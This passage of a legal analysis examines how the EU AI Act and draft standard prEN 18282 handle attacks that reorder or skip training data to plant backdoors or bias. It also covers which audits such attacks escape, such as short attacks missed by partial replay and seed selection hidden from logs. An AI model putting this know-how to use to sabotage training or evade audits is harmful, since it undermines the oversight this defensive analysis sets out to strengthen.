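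If the attacker were an employee, the provider would have a better argument. The Act doesn't define "third party", and an employee with permission to edit the training code is not obviously one. *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence*, a training text on AI and data protection, illustrates the difficulty by defining cybersecurity as protection from "external actors" and then giving disgruntled employees as its first example. The robustness duty doesn't easily cover sabotage by an employee either, because Nolte and colleagues interpret it as limited to unintentional causes.

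Article 15(1) probably covers attacks by employees, because it requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity and doesn't mention third parties. The EU's Cybersecurity Act also defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include threats from anyone. It is less clear what the provider should do about employees, because the best defences are organisational, such as having a second engineer approve each change to the training code. Nolte and colleagues observe that Article 15(4) requires organisational measures for robustness, while Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. They consider it unclear whether the cybersecurity duty includes organisational measures anyway.

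#### A cloud trainer repeats and omits examples

A lender sends a cloud company 50,000 customer records to train a model, including the records of 5,000 high-earning women. The company trains the model as agreed, except that it skips 4,000 of those women's records and repeats other records in their place.

The cloud company is a third party, but the lender authorised it to do the training. On a very literal reading, Article 15(5) wouldn't apply, because "unauthorised" describes the party and not what the party did. It makes more sense to ask what the lender authorised. The contract permitted the cloud company to follow a procedure, not to depart from it, just as a locksmith hired to fit a lock has no permission to copy the key. A court would probably take this view, since otherwise the duty wouldn't cover sabotage by anyone the provider hired.

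This case is also closer to data poisoning than the altered shuffle is. If the cloud company had deleted the 4,000 records from the file, it would clearly have manipulated the training data set. Skipping them during training has the same effect on the model, and using a record ten times has much the same effect as adding nine copies of it to the file.

The Act's definition of training data supports this: "data used for training an AI system through fitting its learnable parameters", as quoted in the annotated copy on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. The model never used the skipped records, so they weren't part of its training data. The data it did use contained only 1,000 of the 5,000 high-earning women, which is hardly "sufficiently representative". The lender could therefore have breached Article 10(3) even though the file on its disk was representative. This argument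 doesn't apply if an attacker only changes the order of the records, because the model then uses all of them.

The lender remains responsible to the regulator, and its best protection is the written agreement required by Article 25(4), which it could use to demand logs of the data order and checkpoints. Under the Digital Omnibus, a breach of Article 25(4) can now bring a fine, but that paragraph covers only the agreement and the assistance it promises. The sabotage itself would fall under contract law and perhaps criminal law.

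#### The provider picks a discriminatory order

In the last case, which comes from Ross Anderson, a lender trains its own credit-scoring model on representative data but deliberately feeds it the data in an order that makes it treat women worse. Article 15(5) doesn't apply, because no third party has attacked the system.

Article 10 was written with biased data in mind, and this data isn't biased, so a dispute over whether the article covers the order of training data could go either way. A regulator could argue that the choice of order is one of the "relevant design choices" that data governance must cover, and that the duty to look for possible biases isn't expressly limited to those in the records. The lender would answer that Article 10(2) governs practices for data sets, and that its data sets are exemplary.

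Other duties in the Act apply more clearly. Article 9 requires the provider to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to fundamental rights, wherever in the development process they come from. The technical documentation must describe the training methods, so a lender that left out its deliberate ordering of the data would have incomplete documentation. It must also give the system's accuracy for the specific groups it will be used on.

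That last figure may not reveal much, because Article 15 leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider, as Nolte and colleagues note. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 women who apply are high earners. With a fair shuffle, the model correctly identifies 70 of them and wrongly labels 54 of the other 900 as high earners. With the rigged order, it identifies only 60 and wrongly labels 36. Its accuracy for women rises from 91.6% to 92.4%, even though it refuses loans to ten more women who should have got one.

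Discrimination law would apply more directly. Directive 2004/113 bans sex discrimination in access to goods and services, including loans. The ban includes indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice puts one sex at a particular disadvantage without objective justification. If the model identifies 80% of high-earning men and 60% of high-earning women, it turns down qualified women at twice the rate of qualified men. A claimant wouldn't have to show that the lender intended this or know anything about batches. Once they establish facts from which a court can presume discrimination, the lender has to disprove it. If the claimant could also prove that the lender chose the batch order to disadvantage women, they might have a case for direct discrimination, which is harder to justify.

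The directive applies most naturally to whoever refuses the loan. If the lender had bought the model from another company, the lender would be the obvious defendant, even though the seller had chosen the order of the training data and the lender might not have known about it.

A rejected applicant is also unlikely to have the figures for other applicants. Under Article 77 of the AI Act, equality bodies can obtain a provider's documentation through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices AI systems on sale. If the documents don't show whether the system discriminates, the equality bodies can ask that authority to organise technical tests. These could compare the model's decisions on qualified men and women without anyone having to reconstruct the order of its training data.

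## Technical standards and guidance that fill in the law

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, but a lender can't tell from this whether it must log its training batches or have a second engineer approve changes to its shuffling code. The EU leaves most such details to voluntary technical standards.

### How a standard gains legal effect

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission has requested AI standards, including cybersecurity, robustness, record keeping and dataset quality. The requests went to the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and its counterpart for electrical technology, CENELEC. Their joint committee, JTC 21, writes the standards, and Commission officials attend its meetings as observers. Once CEN and CENELEC publish a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and, if satisfied, has it cited in the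 EU's Official Journal. Anyone who follows this harmonised standard then benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means regulators must assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers.

If a regulator suspects that the lender protects its training runs badly, the lender would normally have to show that its measures are good enough. But if the lender has followed a harmonised standard, the regulator has to show that the measures are inadequate. The standard adds no duties to the Act, because the lender can prove compliance in some other way, though many companies will treat following it as the safest way to comply.

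Under the Act, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements", a rule the European Commission repeats in its draft request to the standards bodies. An annex to each harmonised standard matches its clauses to the Act. If no clause covers tampering with the order of the data, a lender who follows the whole standard still gets no presumption on that point.

### Whether reordering counts as data poisoning

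The draft European standard for Article 15(5) of the Act is CEN-CENELEC's prEN 18282, *Artificial intelligence*. Its scope repeats the Act's list of attacks, and none of its headings mentions data order, sampling or random seeds, so whether it covers data reordering depends heavily on its definitions.

The draft defines data poisoning as an attack in which someone "manipulates data used to train the model" and so affects how the system behaves. Unlike the Act's wording, the definition also covers poisoned data that a finished system looks up or uses while answering. It would therefore cover the journalist's invented hot-dog championship, which chatbots found by searching the web.

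According to a note under the definition, the attack can also be called "data manipulation". Another standard, ISO/IEC 19761, defines that term as "any processing of the data other than a movement of the data" between a program and its storage, or into or out of the program. Loading the same batches in a different order still only moves data from storage into the training program, so on a literal reading a batch reordering attack isn't data poisoning.

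The note shouldn't carry much weight. ISO/IEC 19761 sets out a method for measuring software size by counting data movements, and the term covers everything the method doesn't count. It isn't a security standard, and applying the exclusion to poisoning would be absurd. Copying 250 poisoned documents into a training set also moves data into storage, so the most familiar kind of poisoning would fall outside the definition too. The exclusion may not even cover reordering, because sorting 50,000 examples by loss before feeding them in is processing as well as movement.

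The note also only gives another name for the attack and doesn't explicitly narrow the definition, but a provider's lawyer could still argue that it does. Under the international drafting rules, a note attached to a definition, unlike an ordinary note in a standard, may contain requirements on how to use the term. JTC 21 took the definition from ISO/IEC 27090, a draft international standard on AI security, and added the note, so the lawyer could argue that it must be there for a reason. Deleting the note would be the simplest solution.

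### A wider definition of model poisoning

The draft's definition of model poisoning is much more useful against ordering attacks. It covers the intentional manipulation of, for instance, "model parameters, model architectures, training processes, or pre-trained components". The Act mentions only the last of these. An attacker who rigs the shuffle is manipulating a training process in any ordinary sense. A note lists hidden behaviour, backdoors and degraded performance as the results of such attacks, and Shumailov and colleagues produced all three by choosing or reordering genuine examples. (The same notes treat model poisoning as damage to the model's integrity, so the draft classes lost accuracy as Shumailov and colleagues do, and not as NIST does.)

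This would change the answer in several of the cases that are awkward under the Act:

- An outsider who alters the lender's shuffling code would be carrying out a named attack, model poisoning.
- So would a cloud company that skips 4,000 customers' records during training, and nobody would have to decide whether it had manipulated the data set.
- A tampered network that a provider installs without further training would be covered, because the draft's definition isn't limited to components "used in training".

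Even the one-line patch that fixes a random seed might count, because the draft allows "model parameters" to include hyperparameters (settings the developer chooses before training), and a seed is arguably one of them.

A standard can't change what the Act means, so a regulator would still have to show a breach of Article 15 to fine a lender over a rigged shuffle. But the general duty in Article 15(5) probably covers a rigged shuffle already, in which case the draft only makes an existing requirement explicit. A final standard would also be good evidence of the state of the art, which providers must take into account whether or not they follow the standard.

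The draft is inconsistent, however, because its scope clause copies the Act's narrower wording, in which model poisoning means manipulating pre-trained components. A provider could cite that clause to argue that the standard's measures against model poisoning don't apply to its own training runs. The wide reading seems better, since a definition is meant to settle what a term means throughout a document. JTC 21 could remove the doubt by adding training processes to the scope clause and giving a changed data order as an example.

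Neither definition helps with Ross Anderson's example of a dishonest lender that puts its own data in a discriminatory order. The draft defines cybersecurity for AI systems as resilience against "malicious third parties", and the lender is not a third party. JTC 21 is drafting a separate standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, which would be a more natural place to address that problem.

### Security left to other standards

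The draft deals only with security problems specific to AI. Conventional security for the underlying computers and software still applies, but the draft leaves it to other standards.

A data reordering attack combines a conventional security problem, the break-in, with damage to the model that is specific to AI. A security team working through a conventional checklist may not realise that the file controlling the shuffling matters, while the machine-learning team may assume that someone else is protecting it.

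Standards for passwords and software updates already exist, so dividing the work this way is reasonable in principle, but the draft doesn't tell providers which standards to use. Its list of normative references, the other documents that users of a standard must apply, is empty. An annex recommends controls such as good software engineering practice and including AI in the company's information security management, but the annex is informative, which means providers can comply with the standard without following it. Unless the binding measures against model poisoning restrict who can edit training code, a provider could comply with the whole standard and still let interns change the data loader.

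Under Recital 76, providers should take the underlying infrastructure into account, but a standard that leaves infrastructure out can't create a presumption of conformity for it. A lender relying on prEN 18282 would therefore have to show separately that it had secured its storage and software libraries. Another annex, which is binding, lists the AI-specific assets. If the final version includes the data loader, the sampling code and the random seed, providers will find it much harder to overlook threats to the order of the data.

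### Measures and tests

A provider that follows the draft first describes the system and its circumstances, identifies vulnerabilities and threats, and judges which risks matter. It then chooses measures, tests them and documents the results.

Article 15 names five kinds of attack or weakness. For each, the draft groups measures under the Act's five verbs: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. Here, a control limits or contains the consequences of an attack over time so that the system can keep running at an acceptable risk. The table illustrates each verb for a poisoned dataset and a rigged shuffle, using examples that are not from the draft.

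| | Poisoned stop-sign pictures | Altered shuffling code |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Compare each file's hash with the published one | Have a second engineer approve code changes |
| Detect | Run outlier tests on the pictures | Compare the batches used with those the seed should produce |
| Respond | Pause training and set the suspect pictures aside | Pause training and block the altered library |
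| Resolve | Retrain without the pictures | Restore the code and retrain from a clean checkpoint |
| Control | Check the model's answers against a map of known signs | Use the previous model until the new one passes its tests |

The five headings are useful because they stop a provider from doing only one of these things. A lender that locked down its training code but never checked the batches would have nothing to put under "detect". The draft allows for detection during or after training, and lists deviations from expected operation among the things to look for. A log of the batches would be a good way to detect such deviations.

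The draft also has a clause of less than a page called "poisoning resistance testing". Testing against adversarial inputs, by contrast, has separate headings for choosing the attacks, designing the tests and deciding what the attacker is assumed to know. Those questions matter just as much for poisoning. A provider who tests with mislabelled pictures will learn little about clean-label poisoning, and one who assumes that the attacker can only add data will never test whether the order of the data can be manipulated. The obvious test for poisoning is to plant known poison in a copy of the dataset and see whether the defences catch it. An equivalent test for reordering would be to rig the order of the data in a trial run and see whether anyone notices.

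Where a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the draft lets providers use an alternative if they justify it in the technical documentation. A lender could reasonably say that exact replay costs too much and instead check a random sample of updates, with some tolerance for rounding errors. It might also try to justify doing almost nothing, so the rule's value depends on how carefully regulators read the justifications.

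### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The standards are late, which is partly why the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Most of the dates in this table come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. The dates for prEN 18282 come from its catalogue entry.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for high-risk AI |
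| April 2025 | CEN and CENELEC miss the first deadline |
| August 2025 | They miss the extended deadline |
| 7 May 2026 | The public enquiry on prEN 18282 opens |
| October 2026 | The first harmonised standard under the Act appears, on quality management |
| 12 January 2027 | Publication date foreseen for prEN 18282 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring |
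| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have EU safety rules |

The last two dates were originally 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the Digital Omnibus gave providers an extra 16 months for the first and 12 for the second. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), six days before the first duties would have started.

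In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU has only gained time. That is a fair criticism of the Act's content, which the amendment left mostly unchanged. For cybersecurity, though, the extra time was badly needed, because lenders would otherwise have had to meet Article 15 in August 2026 without a harmonised standard to follow.

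During the enquiry, the national standards bodies collect comments on the draft. Germany's accepted comments until 15 July 2026, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). European Parliament Research found in October that only the quality management standard, EN 18286, was finished and that the rest were in development. A fact sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists prEN 18282 among the unfinished standards. There is no sign that CEN and CENELEC have changed the January date. Publication alone won't create a presumption of conformity, because the Commission still has to review the standard and have it cited.

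EN 18286 gives a rough idea of how long a standard takes to go from enquiry to citation. In October 2025 its enquiry was a few weeks away, and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. If prEN 18282 also takes about a year from the start of its enquiry, it will be cited around May 2027, seven months before the first duties begin. This forecast is uncertain because it rests on one standard and the same bodies have already missed two deadlines.

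EN 18286 has some bearing on data order because it covers the quality management system that Article 17 requires. A draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, is probably no more relevant, because the Act's rule on logs concerns events that a finished system records during use, not the batches used to train it.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure to save time on AI standards. If the enquiry on a draft ends in approval, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote that usually follows and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this with prEN 18282, the first edition could keep the strange note about data movement and the inconsistent scope clause, even if every commenter objected to them.

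Outsiders find it hard to follow any of this. The German edition of the draft costs at least €149.80. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in free access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law, but the ruling doesn't cover drafts. In November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are made, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The Commission had proposed reforms in October that would speed up standard-setting in general and give smaller companies more say, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Speed and openness partly conflict, because reading and answering comments takes time.

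### Guidance outside the harmonised standards

Some providers will turn to other guidance in the meantime. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has published a cybersecurity guideline that matches the Act's requirements to practical measures, but following it gives no presumption of conformity.

NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks has no separate category for data reordering. Reordering fits its broad definition of poisoning but not its definition of model poisoning, which means modifying a trained model directly. Two organisations that both report "no model poisoning" may therefore have checked for different things if one follows NIST and the other follows the European draft.

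The UK government published a voluntary code of practice for AI cyber security in January 2025, and the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) developed it into a European standard, EN 304 223. Management Solutions' *AI cybersecurity standard (ETSI EN 304 223)* lists 13 principles across five stages of a system's life. Under the UK code, developers should protect their infrastructure and supply chain, and record where public training data came from in case somebody has poisoned it. The code doesn't mention the order in which data is used in training, so a developer could record the source of every document and still have no record of the batches.

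According to Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI*, the ETSI standard addresses data poisoning, indirect prompt injection, model obfuscation, and weaknesses that arise from complicated training and deployment. Only the last of these could include a data ordering attack. Management Solutions calls the standard "a harmonized framework", which could mislead a provider. It is a European standard, but it isn't the harmonised standard that the Commission requested for Article 15, so following it doesn't give a provider the presumption of conformity.

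General-purpose models have no harmonised standards, and by October 2026 the Commission hadn't requested any. It refers providers to a voluntary code of practice, whose security commitment covers unauthorised access to a model, unauthorised release and theft. Someone who tampers with the order of the training data might count as having unauthorised access, but the measures are mainly designed to prevent a model from being stolen or leaked. They include protection against insiders, which would also make sabotage harder.

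MITRE, a US non-profit, runs ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry on poisoning training data covers changing the data or its labels. An attack through a doctored software library would fit its entry on compromising the AI supply chain, but that entry describes how the attacker gets in, not what a rigged data order does to the model. A security team using ATLAS as a checklist would be prompted to protect the library but not to check the training batches.

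Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals before the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of the most capable models and let the government block dangerous ones. These provisions address what a model can do rather than how its developer shuffled the training data. An evaluator who tests only the finished model would probably miss a backdoor. The SAFE AI Act would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could at least ask to see the training code and logs.

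## The argument that regulation cannot keep pace, premise by premise

Neither the AI Act nor most of the guidance around it mentions the order of training data. In May 2022, the writer Cory Doctorow pointed out in Pluralistic's *Attacking machine learning training by re-ordering data* that the EU's planned rules contemplated examining data but not its order. As far as he knew, nobody could determine the training order from a finished model, so a regulator who suspected tampering would probably have to take "the prime suspect's word for it".

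Doctorow was writing about one attack and one proposal, and didn't claim that law can never keep up. That broader argument needs four premises:

1. Laws name the attacks that people know about when legislators draft them.
2. New attacks appear faster than legislators can amend the laws.
3. A company has no duty to guard against an attack that the law doesn't name.
4. Even where a company has a duty, no regulator can check whether it has met it.

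The speed at which new attacks appear matters much less if a company's duties extend beyond the attacks the law names. But even a perfectly worded law achieves little if regulators can't check whether companies comply.

### What scholars mean by lag

The worry dates back to at least 1980, when David Collingridge published the version quoted in Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that early on, society can still control a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that control is also politically harder by then, because groups with an interest in keeping the technology have grown up around it.

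Legal scholars call the law's failure to keep up with technology the pacing problem. Marchant (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law*, argues that it is getting worse, because technologies develop ever faster while legislatures, regulators and courts are, if anything, slowing down. Some technologies end up under outdated rules and others under no meaningful oversight.

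Data ordering attacks don't fit the pattern well. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) notes that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely, but researchers published the ordering attack before anyone had documented its use outside a laboratory. The simplest control, a log of the data order, hasn't become expensive either, since it takes up very little space. Collingridge's point about early ignorance does apply in one respect, because nobody has measured how much damage a hostile order could do to a large language model.

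In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) is wary of the metaphor of a race between law and technology, because it treats each as having a measurable position. She separates four problems that people group together as lag. A new technology may need a new law. It may be unclear how an old law applies to the technology. An old law may cover too much or too little, as when a ban on vehicles in a park excludes a silent, harmless car but not a noisy one that flies overhead. Finally, the reason for the old law may have disappeared.

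Ordering attacks mainly create legal uncertainty, because a provider could dispute whether Article 15 covers a manipulated shuffle of the training data. Article 15 also has a gap, since it does not cover a lender that deliberately puts its own data in a discriminatory order. A court ruling or official guidance could settle the uncertainty, but closing the gap would take an amendment or another law.

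### April 2021 and the three years after it

Shumailov and colleagues posted their paper on data ordering on 19 April 2021 and announced the attack in a post on the Cambridge blog Light Blue Touchpaper on 23 April. The European Commission presented its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, 2021). Officials couldn't have read the paper, understood it and changed a finished legal text in two days, so the proposal's omission of data ordering is no evidence of carelessness.

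This is only weak evidence that laws name the attacks known at the time, though, because the proposal also left out attacks that researchers had known about for years. Gu and colleagues described backdoors in downloaded networks in 2017, but the proposal didn't name model poisoning. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius complained in 2021 that it didn't explicitly discuss personal data leaking from models. The adopted Act names both model poisoning and confidentiality attacks. Which attacks legislators name seems to depend more on what somebody has brought to their attention than on what researchers have published.

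Parliament and the Council adopted the Act on 13 June 2024, almost 38 months after the ordering paper appeared. In that time they rewrote the sentence that lists the attacks. Half a dozen more words would have covered the order and selection of training examples. By March 2022, Edwards thought major structural change to the proposal was politically unlikely (*Expert opinion*, 2022), but adding an item to a list isn't structural change. Legislators had enough time to add it, so slow lawmaking doesn't explain the omission.

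Lack of attention is a better explanation. The Cambridge post urged the machine-learning community to examine its assumptions about randomness, but did not address legislators. The security expert Bruce Schneier drew attention to the attack on 25 May 2022, 13 months after it became public, in Schneier on Security's *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data*. Doctorow's column, which credits Schneier, followed within days.

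Even specialists who criticised the Act's cybersecurity rules didn't raise data reordering. Carovano and Meinke's *Improving Fairness and Cybersecurity in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, written while the Act was still a draft, sorts AI-specific threats into four groups: adversarial attacks, data poisoning, privacy theft and model stealing. It defines data poisoning as malicious modifications to training data, which doesn't obviously cover an attack that reorders the data without modifying it. It isn't surprising that members of parliament missed this gap when specialists looking for gaps in the cybersecurity rules missed it too.

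The legislators probably named the attacks they had heard of and relied on the general duty at the start of Article 15 to cover the rest. Bennett Moses recommends much the same technique, a general term with a list of examples that doesn't claim to be complete. The general duty, and the recitals' mention of the underlying infrastructure, might instead suggest that the legislators left ordering out on purpose because they preferred general wording. But if they had wanted to avoid lists, they would be unlikely to have lengthened this one from three kinds of attack or weakness to five.

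A well-informed legislator could also have left out reordering attacks because the attacker needs access to the training pipeline and there was no confirmed case in 2024. The Act and its recitals give no reason for the omission, so all of these explanations are guesses, but slowness is the least likely given the dates.

Bennett Moses also distinguishes uncertainty that a careful drafter could have reduced from uncertainty that nobody could have foreseen. In April 2021, nobody could have foreseen the question of whether Article 15 covers data reordering attacks, but by June 2024 a careful drafter could have answered it.

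### How often a new attack needs a new law

Most new attacks don't require the EU to amend its laws, even though researchers publish attacks far more often than the EU passes amendments. Clean-label poisoning, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced in 2018, works quite differently from flipping labels, but both manipulate a training data set. So do planting 250 documents on the web and adding fine noise to photographs until their gradients match a target. A law that names data poisoning covers all of these attacks, including those researchers invented after the Commission wrote it.

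How often regulation must change depends on how often somebody invents an attack that the existing wording doesn't clearly cover. Among attacks on training data, the difficult cases are those that reorder or select examples without altering any of them. Researchers demonstrated data poisoning in 2006 and ordering attacks in 2021, so a legislature that had dealt with poisoning promptly would have had about 15 years before it needed to revisit its rules. The next gap may be shorter, because far more people now work on these attacks.

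Narrow rules go out of date much sooner. Bennett Moses gives the example of the US Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which was meant to compensate copyright owners for digital copying. Congress wrote it with digital tapes in mind, and it did nothing about the enormous amount of later copying over the internet. A version of Article 15 that required providers to "remove mislabelled examples" would have had the same weakness, because it would have missed clean-label poisoning from the start.

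In the EU, the technical detail has taken longer than the law. The Act went from proposal to adoption in just under 38 months. If CEN and CENELEC publish the cybersecurity standard in January 2027 as planned, it will have taken about 44 months from the Commission's request. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius reported in 2021 that the Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025. The late standards helped to delay the law, although supporters of standards often present them as the quick and flexible part of regulation.

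*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), an article about robots and other physical AI systems, proposes measuring coverage as well as separate delays, including how long it takes to report a change and how long institutions take to respond. For ordering attacks, 13 months passed before Doctorow pointed out the gap, and more than five and a half years have passed without the Act naming them. But a single figure for the law's lag would not show that the Act's general duty probably already covers most ordering attacks by outsiders.

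The EU can also amend the Act reasonably quickly when it wants to. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act, took effect about two years after the Act's adoption, but legislators again did not mention data ordering.

### Unnamed attacks and the "blank cheque"

The premise that companies have no duty to guard against attacks the law doesn't name is wrong for most of the cases that matter under the AI Act, because Article 15 imposes a general duty. Some scholars think law copes with technology best when it doesn't name technologies. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that statutes written for each new invention tend to be brittle, protect established companies and discourage experiments. Dickinson prefers the general principles that courts have developed over centuries. Fairfield likewise writes in *Runaway Technology* that "law can keep up."

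The secretly sexist credit model supports this view, because discrimination law covers it without any rules specific to machine learning. But that law helps only after somebody has been refused a loan and found enough evidence to complain. Article 15 requires precautions beforehand, so companies need to know which precautions to take.

The Act partly handles change without new legislation by referring to the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, explains that this makes the requirements for compliance change over time. If better defences become established, providers have to adopt them or have a good reason not to, and a risk that was acceptable one year may be unacceptable a few years later.

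The requirement that the state of the art be "generally acknowledged" slows this down. A single alarming paper from April 2021 would hardly have counted. The tools for recording and replaying a training run have improved a great deal since then, but if few companies use them, a provider can say that they aren't yet part of the state of the art. Companies may then leave the order of their training data unrecorded because nobody expects them to record it, and regulators may not expect it because companies don't do it. Somebody has to break this circle by declaring what good practice is, and Teichmann expects that to be mainly the standards bodies.

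Carovano and Meinke see this openness as a defect. They compared the draft Act to a "blank cheque" because it relied on undefined terms, such as AI-specific vulnerabilities and model flaws. Companies couldn't tell what the law required of them, or the public what protection it would get. Much of this criticism still applies to the adopted Act, which leaves "model flaws" undefined.

A rule can be both clear and open to new technology, however. Bennett Moses compares several possible laws about car brakes. A law that requires every car to have anti-lock brakes is clear, but shuts out any better kind of brake. A law that sets a maximum stopping distance is nearly as clear and allows any brake that meets the limit. A law that tells everyone to preserve human life covers every future invention, but would hardly change how anyone designs a car.

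The same can be done for training, with a rule requiring providers to be able to show which examples entered each update, and in what order. This would cover reordering, reshuffling and replacement without prescribing any particular software. It would also apply to new training methods, as long as they still learned from examples in steps. A narrower rule such as "record the random seed" is clear but misses an attacker who interferes after the shuffle, while "keep training secure" covers everything but gives an engineer very little guidance.

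Carovano and Meinke propose a different solution. A public AI institute would set binding measures and thresholds for fairness and security, and the European Parliament would approve them. Companies could sell only models on the Pareto frontier, meaning models that no available alternative beats on one measure without being worse on another. Suppose a lender has trained three models:

| Model | Wrong decisions | Test attacks that succeed |
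|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 20% |
| C | 11% | 25% |

Model C makes more mistakes than B and is easier to attack, so the rule would forbid it. Unless the institute had also set a minimum level of security, A and B would both be legal, because A is more accurate and B is more secure.

This is an elegant way to rule out bad trade-offs, but it would do little about data ordering. The frontier depends on which attacks the institute tests, so a new attack doesn't change the frontier until the institute adds a test for it, and Parliament must also vote if the measure is to be binding. That would bring back the delay that general wording avoids. An order log also involves no trade-off with accuracy, since recording the batches doesn't change the model. It requires only storage and engineering time.

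The European standard may answer more of the complaint. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the draft is meant to provide "objective criteria" for judging whether a technical or organisational solution is adequate. If the final criteria cover the training process, a lender will know fairly precisely what to do.

But legislators would then have left the important decisions to two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius predicted that standardisation would be "arguably where the real rule-making" under the Act occurs. Consumer groups struggle to afford to take part in that work, and the European Parliament has no binding veto over the resulting standards. The two scholars also warn that courts might find that the EU has unlawfully delegated its rule-making power. Carovano and Meinke share the worry about democratic control, so they want Parliament to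 vote.

Some of these decisions are political as well as technical. If a standards committee lets auditors replay only 1% of a training run, it accepts that a five-batch attack will usually escape detection. The engineers on the committee have no special authority to judge whether that risk is acceptable for a system that decides who gets a loan.

### What a regulator could find out

Doctorow was right that nobody could recover the order of training from a finished model. That is still true, because the traces in a model are too faint to reconstruct an unknown order. But a regulator doesn't have to trust the suspect. With an order log, checkpoints and the original data, an auditor can replay parts of the run to check whether the log is accurate. Choi and colleagues published their method for checking training data in 2023, a year after Doctorow's column.

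In 2022 the main obstacle was measurement, but for a small model such as a credit scorer, it is now mostly the law. Article 74 of the AI Act gives regulators access to a provider's documentation and training data, and to its source code under stricter conditions. But no article expressly requires the provider to record the order in which it fed the data to the model. If a lender deletes its random seed after training, the regulator may be unable to replay the run, even with a perfect dataset.

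Regulators may also never ask to see the records, and records that no outsider reads will deter few people. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point out that most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance and have to show their technical documentation only to regulators and the bodies involved in assessment.

A reader of Schneier on Security suggested training several models on the same examples in different orders and comparing how they behave. The reader wanted the developer to keep every model, example and order as evidence of fairness, but a regulator could run a similar test without knowing the order the developer had used. Suppose a regulator retrains a lender's credit model 50 times in random orders and finds that the lender's own model treats women worse than all 50. If the lender had also used a random order, its model would have had a one in 51 chance, or about 2%,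 of being the worst. That result would justify a closer look, though it wouldn't prove that the lender had chosen the order deliberately.

This check would also work against a lender that had tried 1,000 seeds and kept the most discriminatory one, a choice that an accurate log can't reveal. Ganesh and colleagues trained 50 small networks for a single experiment, so the check is practical for a model of that size. The regulator would still need the real data and code, and the check would miss an attacker who stayed within the normal range of results. It would probably miss a backdoor too, because the regulator wouldn't know which trigger to test.

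Retraining a large language model 50 times isn't feasible, and the other checks are either very expensive or likely to miss a short attack. Measurement is still the obstacle for these models. If a law required proof that the data order was fair, most developers couldn't yet provide it at a bearable cost.

### Comparing the remedies

The EU already has several legal tools it could use against ordering attacks. The table compares how fast each could respond to a new kind of attack, who makes the decisions, and how much a company would know in advance.

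| Remedy | Speed | Who decides | Certainty for companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| General duty | Immediate | Legislators, then regulators and courts | Low |
| Delegated amendment | Probably a year or so | Commission, with a veto for Parliament and Council | High |
| Harmonised standard | Several years | Standards bodies, then the Commission | High |
| Incident reporting | Weeks after the harm | Companies report, regulators respond | Medium |
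| Inspection of training records | Weeks, if the records exist | Regulators | Medium |
| Liability | Years after the harm | Courts | Low until the first judgments |

#### Delegated amendments

A delegated amendment lets the Commission change limited parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. The Commission can use one to update the annex that lists what a provider's technical documentation must contain, to keep up with technical progress, but not to rewrite Article 15. It could add the random seed, the version of the shuffling code and a hash of the batch log to the annex. Parliament and the Council would have three months to object, or six if they extended the period, which gives them more control than they have over a standard. The Commission has a similar power over the documentation for general-purpose models.

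This requirement looks like the best match for the problem, since the order of training is missing more from the records than from the duty. It would also be easy to reverse if it proved useless, which matters for Collingridge's dilemma. Genus and Stirling find that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with Collingridge's answers to it, which include keeping options open and preferring decisions that people can correct later. Saving checkpoints also keeps options open for a developer, who can go back to a clean one after an attack.

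The amendment's scope would depend on which systems count as high-risk. Edwards describes the draft Act's lists of such systems as political compromises at one point in time, "lacking futureproofing", because nobody had published criteria to justify them. The provider of a model outside the lists would not have to record anything, even if the model had serious effects.

#### Incident reporting

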